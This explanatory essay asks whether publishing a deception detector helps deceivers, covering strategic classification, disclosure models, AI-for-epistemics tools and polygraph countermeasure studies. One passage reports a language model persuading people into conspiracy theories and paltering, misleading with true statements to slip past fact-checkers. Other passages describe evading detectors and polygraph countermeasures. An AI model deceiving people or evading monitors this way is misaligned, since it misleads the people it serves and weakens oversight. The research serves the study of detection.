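# Does publishing a deception detector help deceivers more than the people trying to detect them?

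## What does it mean for a published detector to favour truth-seekers?

A deception detector is any test, rule or model that sorts deceptive people, messages or outputs from honest ones. Examples include polygraphs, spam filters, banks' fraud scores and programs that tell photographs from AI-made images. AI developers have added probes, which are small classifiers that can flag signs of deception in a language model's internal activations. Each of these detectors should catch the deceiver and clear the honest party.

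Disclosure means making something about a detector available to the people it is used on, and publication is disclosure to everyone. A published detector can reach many more users and be checked by outside experts, but deceivers can also study it and change their behaviour. People who build tools for finding the truth tend to assume that publication helps truth-seekers (anyone who relies on the detector's verdicts to decide what or whom to believe) more than it helps deceivers.

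### The claim and its proponents

The usual name for this idea, "asymmetric weapon", comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* quotes him defining it as one that is "stronger in the hands of the good guys" than in those of their opponents. His example was logical debate, which he contrasted with rhetoric and violence, but he said debate has this property only under ideal circumstances that may never occur.

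Lukas Finnveden applied the idea to AI in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it uses "epistemics" to mean how people and institutions work out what is true. Finnveden wants AI's ability to persuade people of true things to be high relative to its ability to persuade them of anything at all. He thinks this matters a great deal because most powerful people do not want a catastrophe and would mostly cause one by mistake, through false beliefs. He also expects early differences to compound, since people with poor tools for finding the truth have trouble telling which new tools are good.

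As evidence that AI can have this property, Finnveden cites a test called "web of lies", in which the models of the time seemed much better at persuading people of true things than of false ones. He asked whether this was only because developers had trained the models to be honest, which would make them reluctant to lie. According to the notes to *What's important in AI for epistemics*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which ran the test, answered that as far as he knew, the team had no trouble getting the model to lie.

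Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools including software that highlights misleading rhetoric as people read, public scores for how reliable politicians' and pundits' past statements were, and a way to trace any claim to its original evidence. These are deception detectors for public life, and Forethought expects most of their value to come from deterrence, because fewer people will lie if they know that lies will make them look bad.

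Forethought makes the plainest version of the claim in a footnote to its 2026 essay on the good, bad and ugly ways AI could affect epistemics. Suppose that readers use rhetoric highlighting and provenance tracing by default, and politicians respond with subtler language. Forethought still judges the net effect strongly positive, because provenance is hard to fake and because removing overt rhetoric is a gain even if slippery language replaces it. It calls such technology "inherently defence-favoured", but adds that it has not explored the question deeply.

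The same Forethought essay concedes that deception becomes more sophisticated as epistemics improve, and that malicious actors could use AI to sabotage the tools that help people understand events. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, also from 2026, names two risks as the largest. One is that a powerful tool steers its users away from the truth in ways nobody can detect, because many domains have no reliable answers to train it against. The other is that the public comes to trust a bad tool early and then cannot displace it. To address misplaced trust, Forethought proposes openness, so that outsiders can inspect how a tool works and settle disputes about it. Publication is therefore part of the design, and whether the design works depends heavily on how publication affects deceivers.

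### Why a good persuader is a poor guide

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) later tested Finnveden's comparison on a much larger scale, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated its truth from 0 to 100. A language model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory in a text conversation, in which the participant could send up to ten messages. Afterwards, the participant rated the theory again. The experiments used unsure people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have confounded the comparison. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

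The first three experiments all used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, under different conditions. The effect size g is the change in belief divided by the spread (standard deviation) of initial beliefs.

| Condition | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stripped out | 1,092 | +13.6 points (g = 1.19) | −12.1 points (g = 1.06) |
| Standard model | 814 | +11.9 points (g = 1.03) | −12.9 points (g = 1.11) |
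| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 points (g = 0.38) | −11.0 points (g = 0.92) |

These values of g look very large partly because the analysis kept only people who started between 25 and 75, which makes the spread small. The shifts in points are easier to interpret. The two directions did not differ significantly in either of the first two conditions. The standard safeguards made almost no difference, since the ordinary model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting a conspiracy theory.

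Truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one. After a follow-up conversation that corrected the falsehoods, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. The debunking conversations also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the conversations promoting a theory had little effect on them. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

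The big asymmetry appeared only when the researchers told the model to be accurate. Anyone running a model to deceive people would leave that instruction out. Even with the instruction, the model moved people towards false theories, although only about 6% of its checkable claims were clearly false. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, and note that fact-checkers and automated deception monitors may both struggle with it. Paltering is a good example of evasion because it changes what the detector measures while leaving the deception the same. Forethought's politicians do roughly the same thing when they turn to subtler language.

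One reason to think a published detector favours truth-seekers is that its makers train it to distinguish honest cases from deceptive ones. Nobody can instruct a spam filter to argue for a lie, as they could a tool built to persuade. But a liar can still learn from a detector's verdicts which lies get through. Its training therefore gives it an advantage on the day of release, but it is unclear how much of that advantage remains once deceivers can respond.

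### Levels of access

How deceivers can respond depends on what they get. Take the plagiarism checker that a university runs on student essays, and a student who has copied part of one. There are four levels of access:

- The principle. The student knows that the checker looks for passages that match other texts.
- The exact rule. The student knows that it flags any run of eight matching words.
- The ability to submit cases and see results. The student can upload a draft and read the similarity score before handing the essay in.
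- The full model. The student has a copy of the software and its database on a laptop, can run it any number of times unobserved, and can look up which passages raise the score.

A student who can submit text to the detector can reword a copied paragraph, check the score, and reword it again until the flag disappears, even if the rule is secret. With the full model, the student can do this in private, leaving no record of failed attempts for the university to notice. An exact rule that is simple enough to apply by hand also lets the student test each rewording. A student who knows only the principle has to guess, and finds out whether the guess was good only after handing in the essay.

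Forethought's rhetoric highlighter would have a "write mode" that shows authors which passages it flags in their own drafts, so that careful writers can avoid misrepresenting something by accident. A propagandist could just as easily use it to reword an insinuation until it is no longer flagged. Forethought expects some gaming of its tools, and for tests of AI systems it suggests varying the methods from time to time so that developers cannot aim at a fixed target. This is sensible, but it means withholding part of the method, which is in tension with Forethought's view that auditable methods are probably essential if the public is to trust reliability scores.

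Truth-seekers need feedback too, but they often don't get it. A deceiver who can query a detector gets its verdict in seconds, while the person he deceives may never learn the truth. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. When they didn't see the answers, the always-wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so they did no better than if they had ignored the adviser's track record. Only people who were already very confident showed an advantage for true claims.

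### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each case a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive cases flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest cases flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Separation is how far the scores of deceptive cases lie from those of honest ones, regardless of the threshold. Researchers report it as an effect size (d or g), which is the difference between the two average scores divided by their standard deviation, or as an accuracy index, the area under the ROC curve. That curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The index equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both sets of scores follow bell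 curves of equal width, the index is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an index of 0.90 corresponds to a d of about 1.8.

None of these numbers depends on the base rate, the share of all tested cases that are deceptive, but the chance that a flagged case is deceptive depends on it heavily. The standard illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an American scientific panel's review of the government's use of lie tests on its own staff. In the example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, a base rate of 0.1%, and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the panel thought a real polygraph could achieve.

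| Threshold | Spies flagged | Spies passed | Loyal staff flagged | Loyal staff passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the threshold set to catch most spies, investigators have about 200 loyal employees to clear for each spy they find. With the threshold set to spare loyal staff, the test classifies more than 99.5% of people correctly and passes 8 of the 10 spies. (A test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.)

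Overall accuracy hides the harm from disclosure wherever deception is rare. If the two spies whom the lenient test still catches read a manual and learn to beat it, the detector catches no spies, but its percentage of correct verdicts drops only from 99.53 to 99.51. A study of disclosure therefore needs to report the share of deceivers caught at a stated false positive rate.

### Four effects of publication

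Publication changes these quantities through four separate routes, and arguments about openness often go wrong by counting only one or two.

Deceivers evade a published detector, which lowers its true positive rate. How far the rate falls depends on how much access they have to the detector, how much effort evasion takes, and whether evasion weakens the deception. For example, a fraudster who can pass the check only by asking for less money gains less from the fraud.

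Honest people also adapt to a published detector. A student who knows how a plagiarism checker works will put quotation marks around quotations, which lowers the false positive rate. But adaptation can also be wasteful. For example, Forethought worries that public reliability scores would reward people for making only boring statements or for deleting old ones that had aged badly. The National Research Council found no research on whether innocent people could improve their chances of passing a polygraph by using countermeasures, which are deliberate acts meant to alter the result.

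More people can use a detector once it is published, which raises coverage, the share of all cases to which somebody applies it. A secret detector does not help a reader, a small bank or a local newspaper that cannot get it, however good its separation. Wide coverage may also lower the base rate of deception, if Forethought is right about deterrence.

Publishing a detector lets outsiders find its faults. Their reports can lead to repairs, or show that the detector never deserved the trust people placed in it. Learning that a lie test is weak helps the officials who use it, because those who overrate a test may relax their other precautions, as the National Research Council warned. But it can also make the test less useful by making examinees less afraid of it. The Council attributed much of the polygraph's practical value to examinees' belief that it works, and knew of no evidence that people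 confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real.

### What evidence would settle the question

The comparison that matters is a detector's performance before and after disclosure, on people who are able to adapt, set beside the change in coverage. If deceptive cases are as likely as others to meet the detector, then the share of all deception that it catches is

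coverage × true positive rate.

A hypothetical private detector that covers 10% of cases and flags 80% of the deceptive ones catches 8% of all deception. If publication cuts the true positive rate to 50% but raises coverage to 40%, the detector catches 20%, so truth-seekers gain even though a larger share of the deceivers it checks evade it. If publication cuts the true positive rate to 5%, the detector catches at most 5% even with complete coverage, so truth-seekers lose. For honest parties, the risk of false accusation depends on coverage and the false positive rate. If that rate stays the same, quadrupling coverage quadruples the number of false accusations.

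Very little of the published evidence on detectors takes this form. Formal models can predict when the true positive rate should fall steeply, but measuring the actual fall requires tests on deceivers who have the published information, a reason to use it and time to practise. Most accuracy figures come from people who have none of these. The National Research Council calculated a median accuracy index of 0.86 from 52 sets of laboratory polygraph data, and stressed that the figure applied to examinees who were untrained in countermeasures and faced no serious consequences for failing. Such figures measure accuracy before deceivers learn to use the published information, but not after. Demonstrations that somebody beat a detector once show that evasion is possible, but not how many deceivers would manage it or how many more people now use the tool.

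A good test would assign disclosure at random, or follow a detector through its release, and would measure again after the detector's owner has had a chance to update it. It would also vary the level of access, because the choice is seldom between total secrecy and total openness. Researchers on synthetic media call the problem of deciding who gets access the "detection dilemma". The test would also record which deceivers adapt. The National Research Council was most concerned about serious security threats with "a strong incentive and sufficient resources" to use countermeasures. If disclosure leaves the catch rate unchanged among casual rule-breakers but reduces it to zero among trained spies, the average catch rate will barely change, but an agency that bought the test to find trained spies will no longer catch any with it.

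## When should disclosure weaken a detector, in theory?

Computer scientists call the problem of scoring people who adapt to the scoring rule "strategic classification", and they call the adaptation "gaming". Economists have studied closely related problems since the 1970s. Their models imply that disclosure does the most damage when deceivers can easily imitate honest parties, and that it may do none when deceivers would lose more by imitating them than they would gain by passing as honest.

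### A rule that anticipates gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set out the standard model as a game with two moves:

1. The owner, whom they call Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects every possible case. She knows what it costs people to change their features.
2. Each person, called Contestant, looks at the rule and either stays put or switches to the cheapest case that the rule accepts. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so people will make any change that costs less than 2.

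The owner wins when her verdict matches what the person was before the change.

The paper's opening example is a school that knows that children from homes with many books tend to do well. Suppose the school wants to admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and every family will spend up to the price of 60 books to get a place. If the school publishes a cutoff of 100, every family with more than 40 books buys the rest and gets in. But the school can anticipate this and publish a cutoff of 160. Then only families that already own more than 100 books will find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted, even though everybody knows the rule.

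Hardt and colleagues prove that this works whenever costs are "separable", which roughly means that each case has a score and the cost of moving between two cases is the difference between their scores. The best rule is then a single cutoff on the score, raised by the largest cost that people will accept to pass. The owner gains nothing from a feature that people can change at no cost, however well it predicted honesty before she published.

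When a spammer changes a message to evade a filter, the main cost is lost revenue. He can add or cut words freely, but the message is useless to him without its link to malware. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Half the reviews were spam, and simulated spammers changed theirs to get past the filter. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and when it was deliberately given the wrong costs. But the researchers set the costs by hand, and no real spammers took part. The experiment shows that anticipating evasion helps a filter's owner who knows roughly what evasion costs.

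Even when the method works, it burdens honest parties. A family with 120 books has to buy 40 it will never read to get a place it would have had without them if nobody gamed the rule. The method also assumes that everyone values passing equally. If a family with no books is willing to buy 200, its child gets in under either cutoff.

The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues show that when costs are not separable, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to local optima, meaning rules that no small adjustment would improve. These are worst-case results, so an owner may still find a good rule in a particular case, but she has no guarantee of finding one.

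### The cost difference between honest and deceptive parties

In the school example, all families pay the same price for a book and differ only in how many they start with. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied applicants who start with the same education but face different costs for getting more. An employer cannot see which applicants will produce 1 and which will produce 2. Education does not affect productivity in this example, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer announces that anyone with at least y* units will earn 2 and everyone else 1.

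A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − y* if he gets the education and 1 if he doesn't, so he skips it when y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2 if she gets it, so she does when y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants perfectly, even though everybody knows the rule. If education cost both groups y, no requirement would work, because one high enough to deter the less productive applicants would also deter the more productive ones. Spence calls the difference in cost his "critical assumption". He also distinguishes signals, which people can alter, from indices such as age, which they can't. An index that distinguished liars from honest people would be ideal for a published detector, but few detectors have one.

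Both models imply that a published detector stays accurate if passing it is worth the effort for honest parties but not for deceivers. This depends as much on what each party gains by passing as on how hard passing is. A spy may value passing a polygraph far more than a loyal employee does, so a countermeasure that takes months to learn could deter the employee but not the spy.

The difference in effort can also disappear without anybody publishing anything. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool sent letters that matched the job posts more closely, and the correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and larger among experienced employers. Employers' preference for tailored letters had never been a secret.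 Tailoring was informative largely because it took effort, and when it no longer did, employers turned to applicants' work histories, which are harder to produce on demand.

### Tests that people can falsify

The school could always ask for more books, but many tests have a maximum score. A car's emissions cannot fall below zero, and a photograph cannot look more than perfectly authentic. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best public test in such cases. Its main example is emissions testing, where manufacturers have used "defeat devices" that cut a car's emissions only during the test. In the model, a manufacturer can secretly make a car look cleaner than it is, at a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and gets a payoff of 1 if the regulator approves the car.

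The best test uses a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. Cars that meet the legal standard but miss the stricter one then cheat their way up to it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because it leads the regulator to the right verdict. How well the test performs depends on the cost of cheating. In one of their examples, cars range evenly from 3 units below the legal standard to 2 units above it, and faking an improvement of d units costs k × d/(1 + d). Their formulas then give these results:

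| Cost of cheating (k) | Standard used in the test | Compliant cars approved | Cars just below the legal standard approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 unit above the legal one | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 2 units above (the ceiling) | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | 2 units above (the ceiling) | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | no standard helps | 0% | 0% |

When k is 2, the test is perfect. When k is 1.3, even the strictest standard is too easy to fake, because the maker of a car just short of the legal standard can reach the ceiling for 0.87, and approval is worth 1. The regulator therefore approves 13% of such cars anyway, so their makers gain nothing by cheating. When k is 1, she must also reject a fifth of the compliant cars, because guaranteed approval at the ceiling would tempt the makers of very dirty cars to cheat. When cheating is free, the test provides no information, and she rejects every car because the average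 car in this example is below standard.

This is the best that any test can do in the model, but the owner has to know what cheating costs and announce that she will let some bad cases through at random. A bank would have trouble defending that policy for suspicious payments. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that owners who can observe how much falsification is going on can do better by marking down good results accordingly. This helps most when cheating costs little, and it is the only approach that works when cheating costs nothing.

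### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Some people are better at gaming than others, for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model this with a score

x = η + mβγ,

where η is what the person's score would be without gaming, γ is the person's skill at gaming, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is the weight that the owner puts on the score. The owner wants to estimate η. If everyone had the same γ, gaming would raise all scores by the same amount and she could subtract it. When γ varies, a high score may belong to a good borrower or to a good gamer, and the more weight she gives the score, the harder it is to tell them apart.

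In their numerical example, m is 1, and η and γ vary equally and independently. If the owner puts weight β on the score and corrects for the average amount of gaming, her mean squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. If she fits her rule to data from before anyone gamed it, she uses a weight of 1 and her error is 1.00, the same as if she threw the scores away. If she keeps refitting the rule as people respond, the weight settles at 0.68 and the error at about 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of about 0.29, because a lower weight gives people less reason to game.

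The lower weight is hard to stick to. Once people have responded to 0.59, the data they produce would justify a weight of about 0.74, and an owner who raises the weight to match brings the gaming back. Competition makes this harder, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't. The result also assumes that gaming skill is of no value to the owner, but a college might reasonably want students who are good at preparing for tests. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built a similar model with several features and tested it in a field experiment in Kenya.

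### When secrecy itself costs accuracy

An owner who dislikes these compromises might prefer to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. In Germany, for example, campaigners collected credit reports from the public to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's secret score.

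Hiding a rule can be worse than publishing it if people can partly work it out, according to *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021). In the paper's example, a bank raises its loan cutoff to allow for gaming, as Hardt and colleagues recommend, and then hides it. Applicants guess the cutoff from past cases, such as their friends' loans, and change their applications to reach it. The "price of opacity" is the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

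Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy when the share of people whose verdict differs between the public and secret rules is more than twice the public rule's error rate. These people would all pass under the public rule and fail under the secret one. Because a verdict is either yes or no, exactly one of the two rules is wrong about each of them. Under this condition, the public rule makes so few mistakes overall that it can be wrong about fewer than half of these people, so the secret rule is wrong about more than half.

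Small errors in guessing a hidden cutoff can cause many wrong decisions. In one simulation, applicants' scores followed a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the upper half deserved to pass, and applicants were willing to raise their scores by as much as 2. The best public cutoff was about 2, so the 48% of applicants who started between 0 and 2 all had to move up to it to pass. An applicant who guessed 1.95 would move to 1.95 and fail. Hiding the cutoff added about 50 percentage points to the error rate when applicants saw only a few past cases. The added error levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 cases, even though applicants' guesses were nearly right by then.

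With 20,222 real loan applications from the lending site Prosper and simulated gaming, the price was about 9 points when applicants saw few cases and still about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few cases to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom the public rule would have approved were turned down. People with few connections on the site had the least to go on. ("Creditworthy" here means that Prosper's own risk score was good, which is a weaker test than repayment.)

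These results compare a raised cutoff that people know with the same cutoff kept secret, so they do not show that secrecy is generally worse. Ghalme and colleagues found cases in which the price of opacity was negative, and they note that an ordinary cutoff kept secret can beat the best public rule. Secrecy also stops being a problem if the bank can predict how applicants will guess, because it can then design its rule around their guesses. The argument against secrecy is strongest for credit scores and admissions, where good candidates have to do something to pass, and much weaker for a lie test that honest people can pass just by telling the truth.

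Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reach a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. People in their model cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as applicants do when universities publish last year's cutoffs. Hiding the rule can multiply the owner's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ now measures how slowly people forget old rules. If each older rule counts for 90% as much as the one after it, the factor is ten. In other conditions, the factor is the number of cases that people can make look like a single one. Both factors are for the worst possible sequence of applicants and assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it, so a real detector could lose much less.

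In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) identify conditions under which publishing an algorithm makes it more accurate than keeping it secret. They argue that firms should use openness to push people towards features the firms want, but add that users are not always better off.

The best policy may lie between secrecy and full disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two thirds of applicants are qualified, and an unqualified applicant can imitate them at a cost of 0.75, where passing is worth 1. If the detector's owner publishes the exact rule, every unqualified applicant imitates them and passes, so accuracy is 67%. If she reveals only that it is one of two rules, and applicants think imitation has an even chance of working, the attempt is worth only 0.5 to them.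 None of them try, and accuracy is 100%. Similarly, a company might tell job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees, which helps people who know the subject more than people who would have to memorise answers. But finding the best amount to reveal is NP-hard in general, and partial disclosure fails if deceivers can submit cases until they learn which rule is in use.

### An illustrative calculation

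None of these models includes the people who gain access to a detector when it is published. This example uses invented numbers. A detector gives honest cases an average score of 0 and deceptive cases an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If it flags everything above 1, it catches 84% of deceptive cases and wrongly flags 16% of honest ones.

The owner publishes the detector, and half of the deceivers learn to lower their scores by 1.5. The detector now flags only 31% of that half, so the overall true positive rate falls to about 57%. The owner can get back to 84% by lowering the threshold to about 0, but the detector then flags 51% of honest people. Later results depend on whether honest people adapt too.

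| Who lowers their score by 1.5 | Threshold | Deceptive cases flagged | Honest cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Half of the deceivers | 1 | 57% | 16% |
| Half of the deceivers | about 0 | 84% | 51% |
| Half of each group | 0.25 | 78% | 22% |
| Everybody | −0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| All honest parties, no deceivers | 0.25 | 96% | 4% |

If everybody's score shifts equally, the detector's owner can move the threshold by the same amount and lose no accuracy. If only half of the liars and half of the honest people shift their scores, moving the threshold recovers most of the lost accuracy but not all of it, because uneven adaptation makes the scores less informative, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. If only honest people can shift their scores, publication makes the detector more accurate than it was in secret. The verifiability approach, an interview method that invites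 people to give details an investigator could check, aims for this result.

Now add coverage, and go back to the case in which half of the deceivers evade the detector and nobody else adapts. A secret detector applied to 20% of cases catches 0.20 × 84% = 17% of all deception. A public one applied to 60% of cases catches 0.60 × 57% = 34%, twice as much. The public detector breaks even at a coverage of about 29%. More generally, publication raises the share of deception caught if

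coverage after ÷ coverage before > true positive rate before ÷ true positive rate after.

The right-hand side is about 1.46, so coverage has to grow by about half for publishing to break even. If a detector covers more than 68% of cases, its coverage cannot grow that much, and its owner would lose by publishing. If all the deceivers, rather than half, learned to evade it, the true positive rate would be 31% and the threshold would fall to about 55%.

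Much of the harm from publication falls on honest people. The share of honest cases flagged rises from 3.2% (16% of 20%) to 9.6% (16% of 60%). If 100 out of every 10,000 cases are deceptive, the secret detector catches 17 of them and flags 317 honest people, while the public one catches 34 and flags 950. For each additional deceiver caught, about 36 more honest people are flagged. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look at an email, but it would be hard to justify if a flag led to someone losing their job.

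The calculation assumes that the secret detector stays secret and that nobody evades it, which favours secrecy. It also assumes that deceivers cannot practise with feedback until their scores match those of honest people, and that they are no more likely than anyone else to avoid being checked. The last assumption favours publication, because deceivers who know which channels use the detector can move to ones that don't. If about half of the deceivers in the checked channels moved, the public detector would catch no more deception than the secret one.

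## Does reading about the polygraph help guilty people pass it?

Textbooks have explained for decades how polygraph examiners choose their questions and score the charts, and anybody can download a free manual on how to beat the test. Psychologists have measured the effect of this knowledge by having participants commit mock thefts, telling some of them more about the test than others, and then testing everyone. Guilty participants who only read about the test have not done measurably better than those who knew nothing about it, while about half of those who rehearsed with a coach have passed. But the experiments on reading are small enough that they could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a security agency.

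### How the comparison question test scores a person

American police mostly use the comparison question test, which compares a person's reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions are about the crime, such as "Did you take that ring?" Comparison questions are about vague misdeeds that most people have committed, such as "Before you were 18, did you ever take something that didn't belong to you?" The examiner words the comparison questions so that the person answers no, and expects this answer to be false or at least to worry the person. In theory, guilty people react more to the relevant questions, and innocent people, who can truthfully deny the crime, react more to the comparison questions.

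*The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception For Subjects With Prior Knowledge* (Rovner, 1986) used a common scoring method. Sensors record sweating, blood pressure, breathing and blood flow in a finger. For each pair of questions, the scorer compares the two reactions on each measure and gives a number from −3 to +3, positive if the comparison question produced the stronger reaction. The examiner goes through the questions at least three times. A total of +6 or more counts as truthful, −6 or less as deceptive, and anything in between as inconclusive.

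Staying calm is not enough to pass, because the score depends on the difference between reactions to relevant and comparison questions. Suppose a thief's sweating rises by 9 units after a relevant question and by 5 after a comparison question. A sedative that halves both reactions leaves 4.5 and 2.5, and general nervousness might raise them to 14 and 10. The relevant question still produces the stronger reaction in both cases. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001) point out in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* that lowering or raising every reaction will at most make the result inconclusive.

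To pass, the thief has to react more strongly to the comparison questions than to the questions about the theft. The usual advice is to exaggerate the comparison reactions by biting the tongue, pressing the toes to the floor or doing mental arithmetic. The thief needs to recognise which kind of question the examiner is asking, react within seconds and keep the examiner from noticing. A manual can explain how to recognise the questions, but the rest takes some physical skill.

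### How the concealed information test scores a person

The concealed information test looks for recognition instead of lying. An examiner might name five weapons, one of which the killer used. The killer should react most strongly to the real weapon, while an innocent person has no reason to react to one more than another. The score is the reaction to the true item minus the average reaction to the false ones. An innocent person has a 1 in 5 chance of reacting most to the true item. With six such questions, the chance of doing so every time is 1 in 15,625.

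A guilty person can beat this test by reacting to the false items until the true one no longer stands out. The National Research Council notes that only people with the concealed knowledge can do this, because nobody else can tell which items are false. Innocent people therefore have little to gain or lose from learning how the test works. Investigators need to protect the details of the crime, because an innocent person who read about the weapon in a newspaper might react to it too.

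The Council found a median accuracy index of 0.88 in 13 data sets on concealed information tests and 0.85 in 37 data sets on comparison question tests. The difference was not statistically significant.

### What reading and practice changed

Rovner recruited 72 men through a newspaper advertisement. Half of them stole a ring from a secretary's desk, and the other half only heard that somebody had stolen it. All of them denied the theft in a comparison question test, and anyone who passed earned a $10 bonus. They spent the 40 minutes before the test in one of three ways:

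- Some men waited with magazines and learned nothing about the test.
- Others received a booklet and an 11-minute recording. These explained the theory of the test, showed photographs of the reactions that examiners look for, and suggested physical and mental countermeasures. The men could reread the booklet, replay the tape and ask questions.
- The rest got the same information and then took two practice tests on a portable polygraph. After each one, they looked at their own charts and discussed them with an experimenter.

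Each group contained 12 guilty and 12 innocent men. The scorer who read the charts did not know who was guilty or what anyone had learned.

| Preparation | Average score, guilty | Average score, innocent | Guilty men who passed | Innocent men who failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.6 | +18.1 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 24 |
| Information | −10.9 | +15.2 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 24 |
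| Information and practice | −5.7 | +5.6 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 24 |

Excluding inconclusive results, the scorer correctly classified 95% of the men with no information, 95% of those with information and 71% of those who had also practised. Rovner's statistics imply that the scores of guilty and innocent men were about 2.5 standard deviations apart with no information, 2.2 with information and 1.1 with practice. If the scores follow bell curves, these correspond to accuracy indexes of about 0.96, 0.94 and 0.79.

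Practice moved the guilty and innocent men's scores towards each other, so the examiner could not have recovered the lost accuracy by choosing a different threshold. The innocent men's scores changed more. Their average after practice was significantly lower than in the other two groups, while the differences among the guilty men could have been due to chance. Failed countermeasures probably don't explain the drop, since only one innocent man in the practice group reported using one. Before the study, Rovner suspected that innocent people would worry less about the comparison questions if they knew what the questions were for. Rehearsing the questions twice may have had this effect, though reading about them hardly did.

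The guilty men were not especially skilful. The three who passed had used controlled breathing, relaxation, rationalisation and, in one case, a deliberate lie in answer to the comparison questions. Another 22 guilty men used countermeasures, many of them the same ones, but did not pass. All 24 men in the information group read a booklet containing the exact rule, but eight of them still could not tell the relevant questions from the comparison questions, so they had not learned enough to use it.

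Rovner thought the combination of information and feedback caused the fall in accuracy, because earlier research had found that having taken a polygraph before made little difference. This is plausible, but no group practised without seeing the charts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of rehearsal. The practice tests were also almost identical to the real one and took place just before it, so Rovner expected a smaller effect in criminal cases.

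### What coaching changed

Charles Honts, a psychologist who has often testified in court about the polygraph, ran a series of experiments with colleagues in which guilty volunteers got personal training. In court testimony quoted by Maschke (2000) in *A Criticism of Honts' Testimony on Countermeasures*, Honts said that trainers read out lists of questions, told the volunteers when to use the countermeasure, watched them do it and corrected them. The volunteers therefore got feedback as well as the rule, although the feedback came from a person instead of the detector.

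The largest of these experiments, by Honts, Raskin and Kircher in 1994, involved 120 people, and about half of those who received training passed. Honts told one court that, across his studies, the average share of trained people who passed ranged from a third to a half. He put the share at only about 15% for computer scoring, which was fairly new at the time. If that figure is right, better scoring can undo much of the effect of coaching, at least until coaches adapt to the computer.

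The concealed information test was also vulnerable to countermeasures. In *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, Honts, Devitt and colleagues (1996) used a staged crime with 40 people and trained some of the guilty ones either to press their toes to the floor or to count backwards by sevens. Both methods made the test less accurate, and pressing the toes worked better.

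Honts has argued in court that reading about countermeasures is not enough to beat a polygraph and that people need hands-on training. This matters to judges because such training is hard to find, so if he is right, a defendant who passed probably did so honestly.

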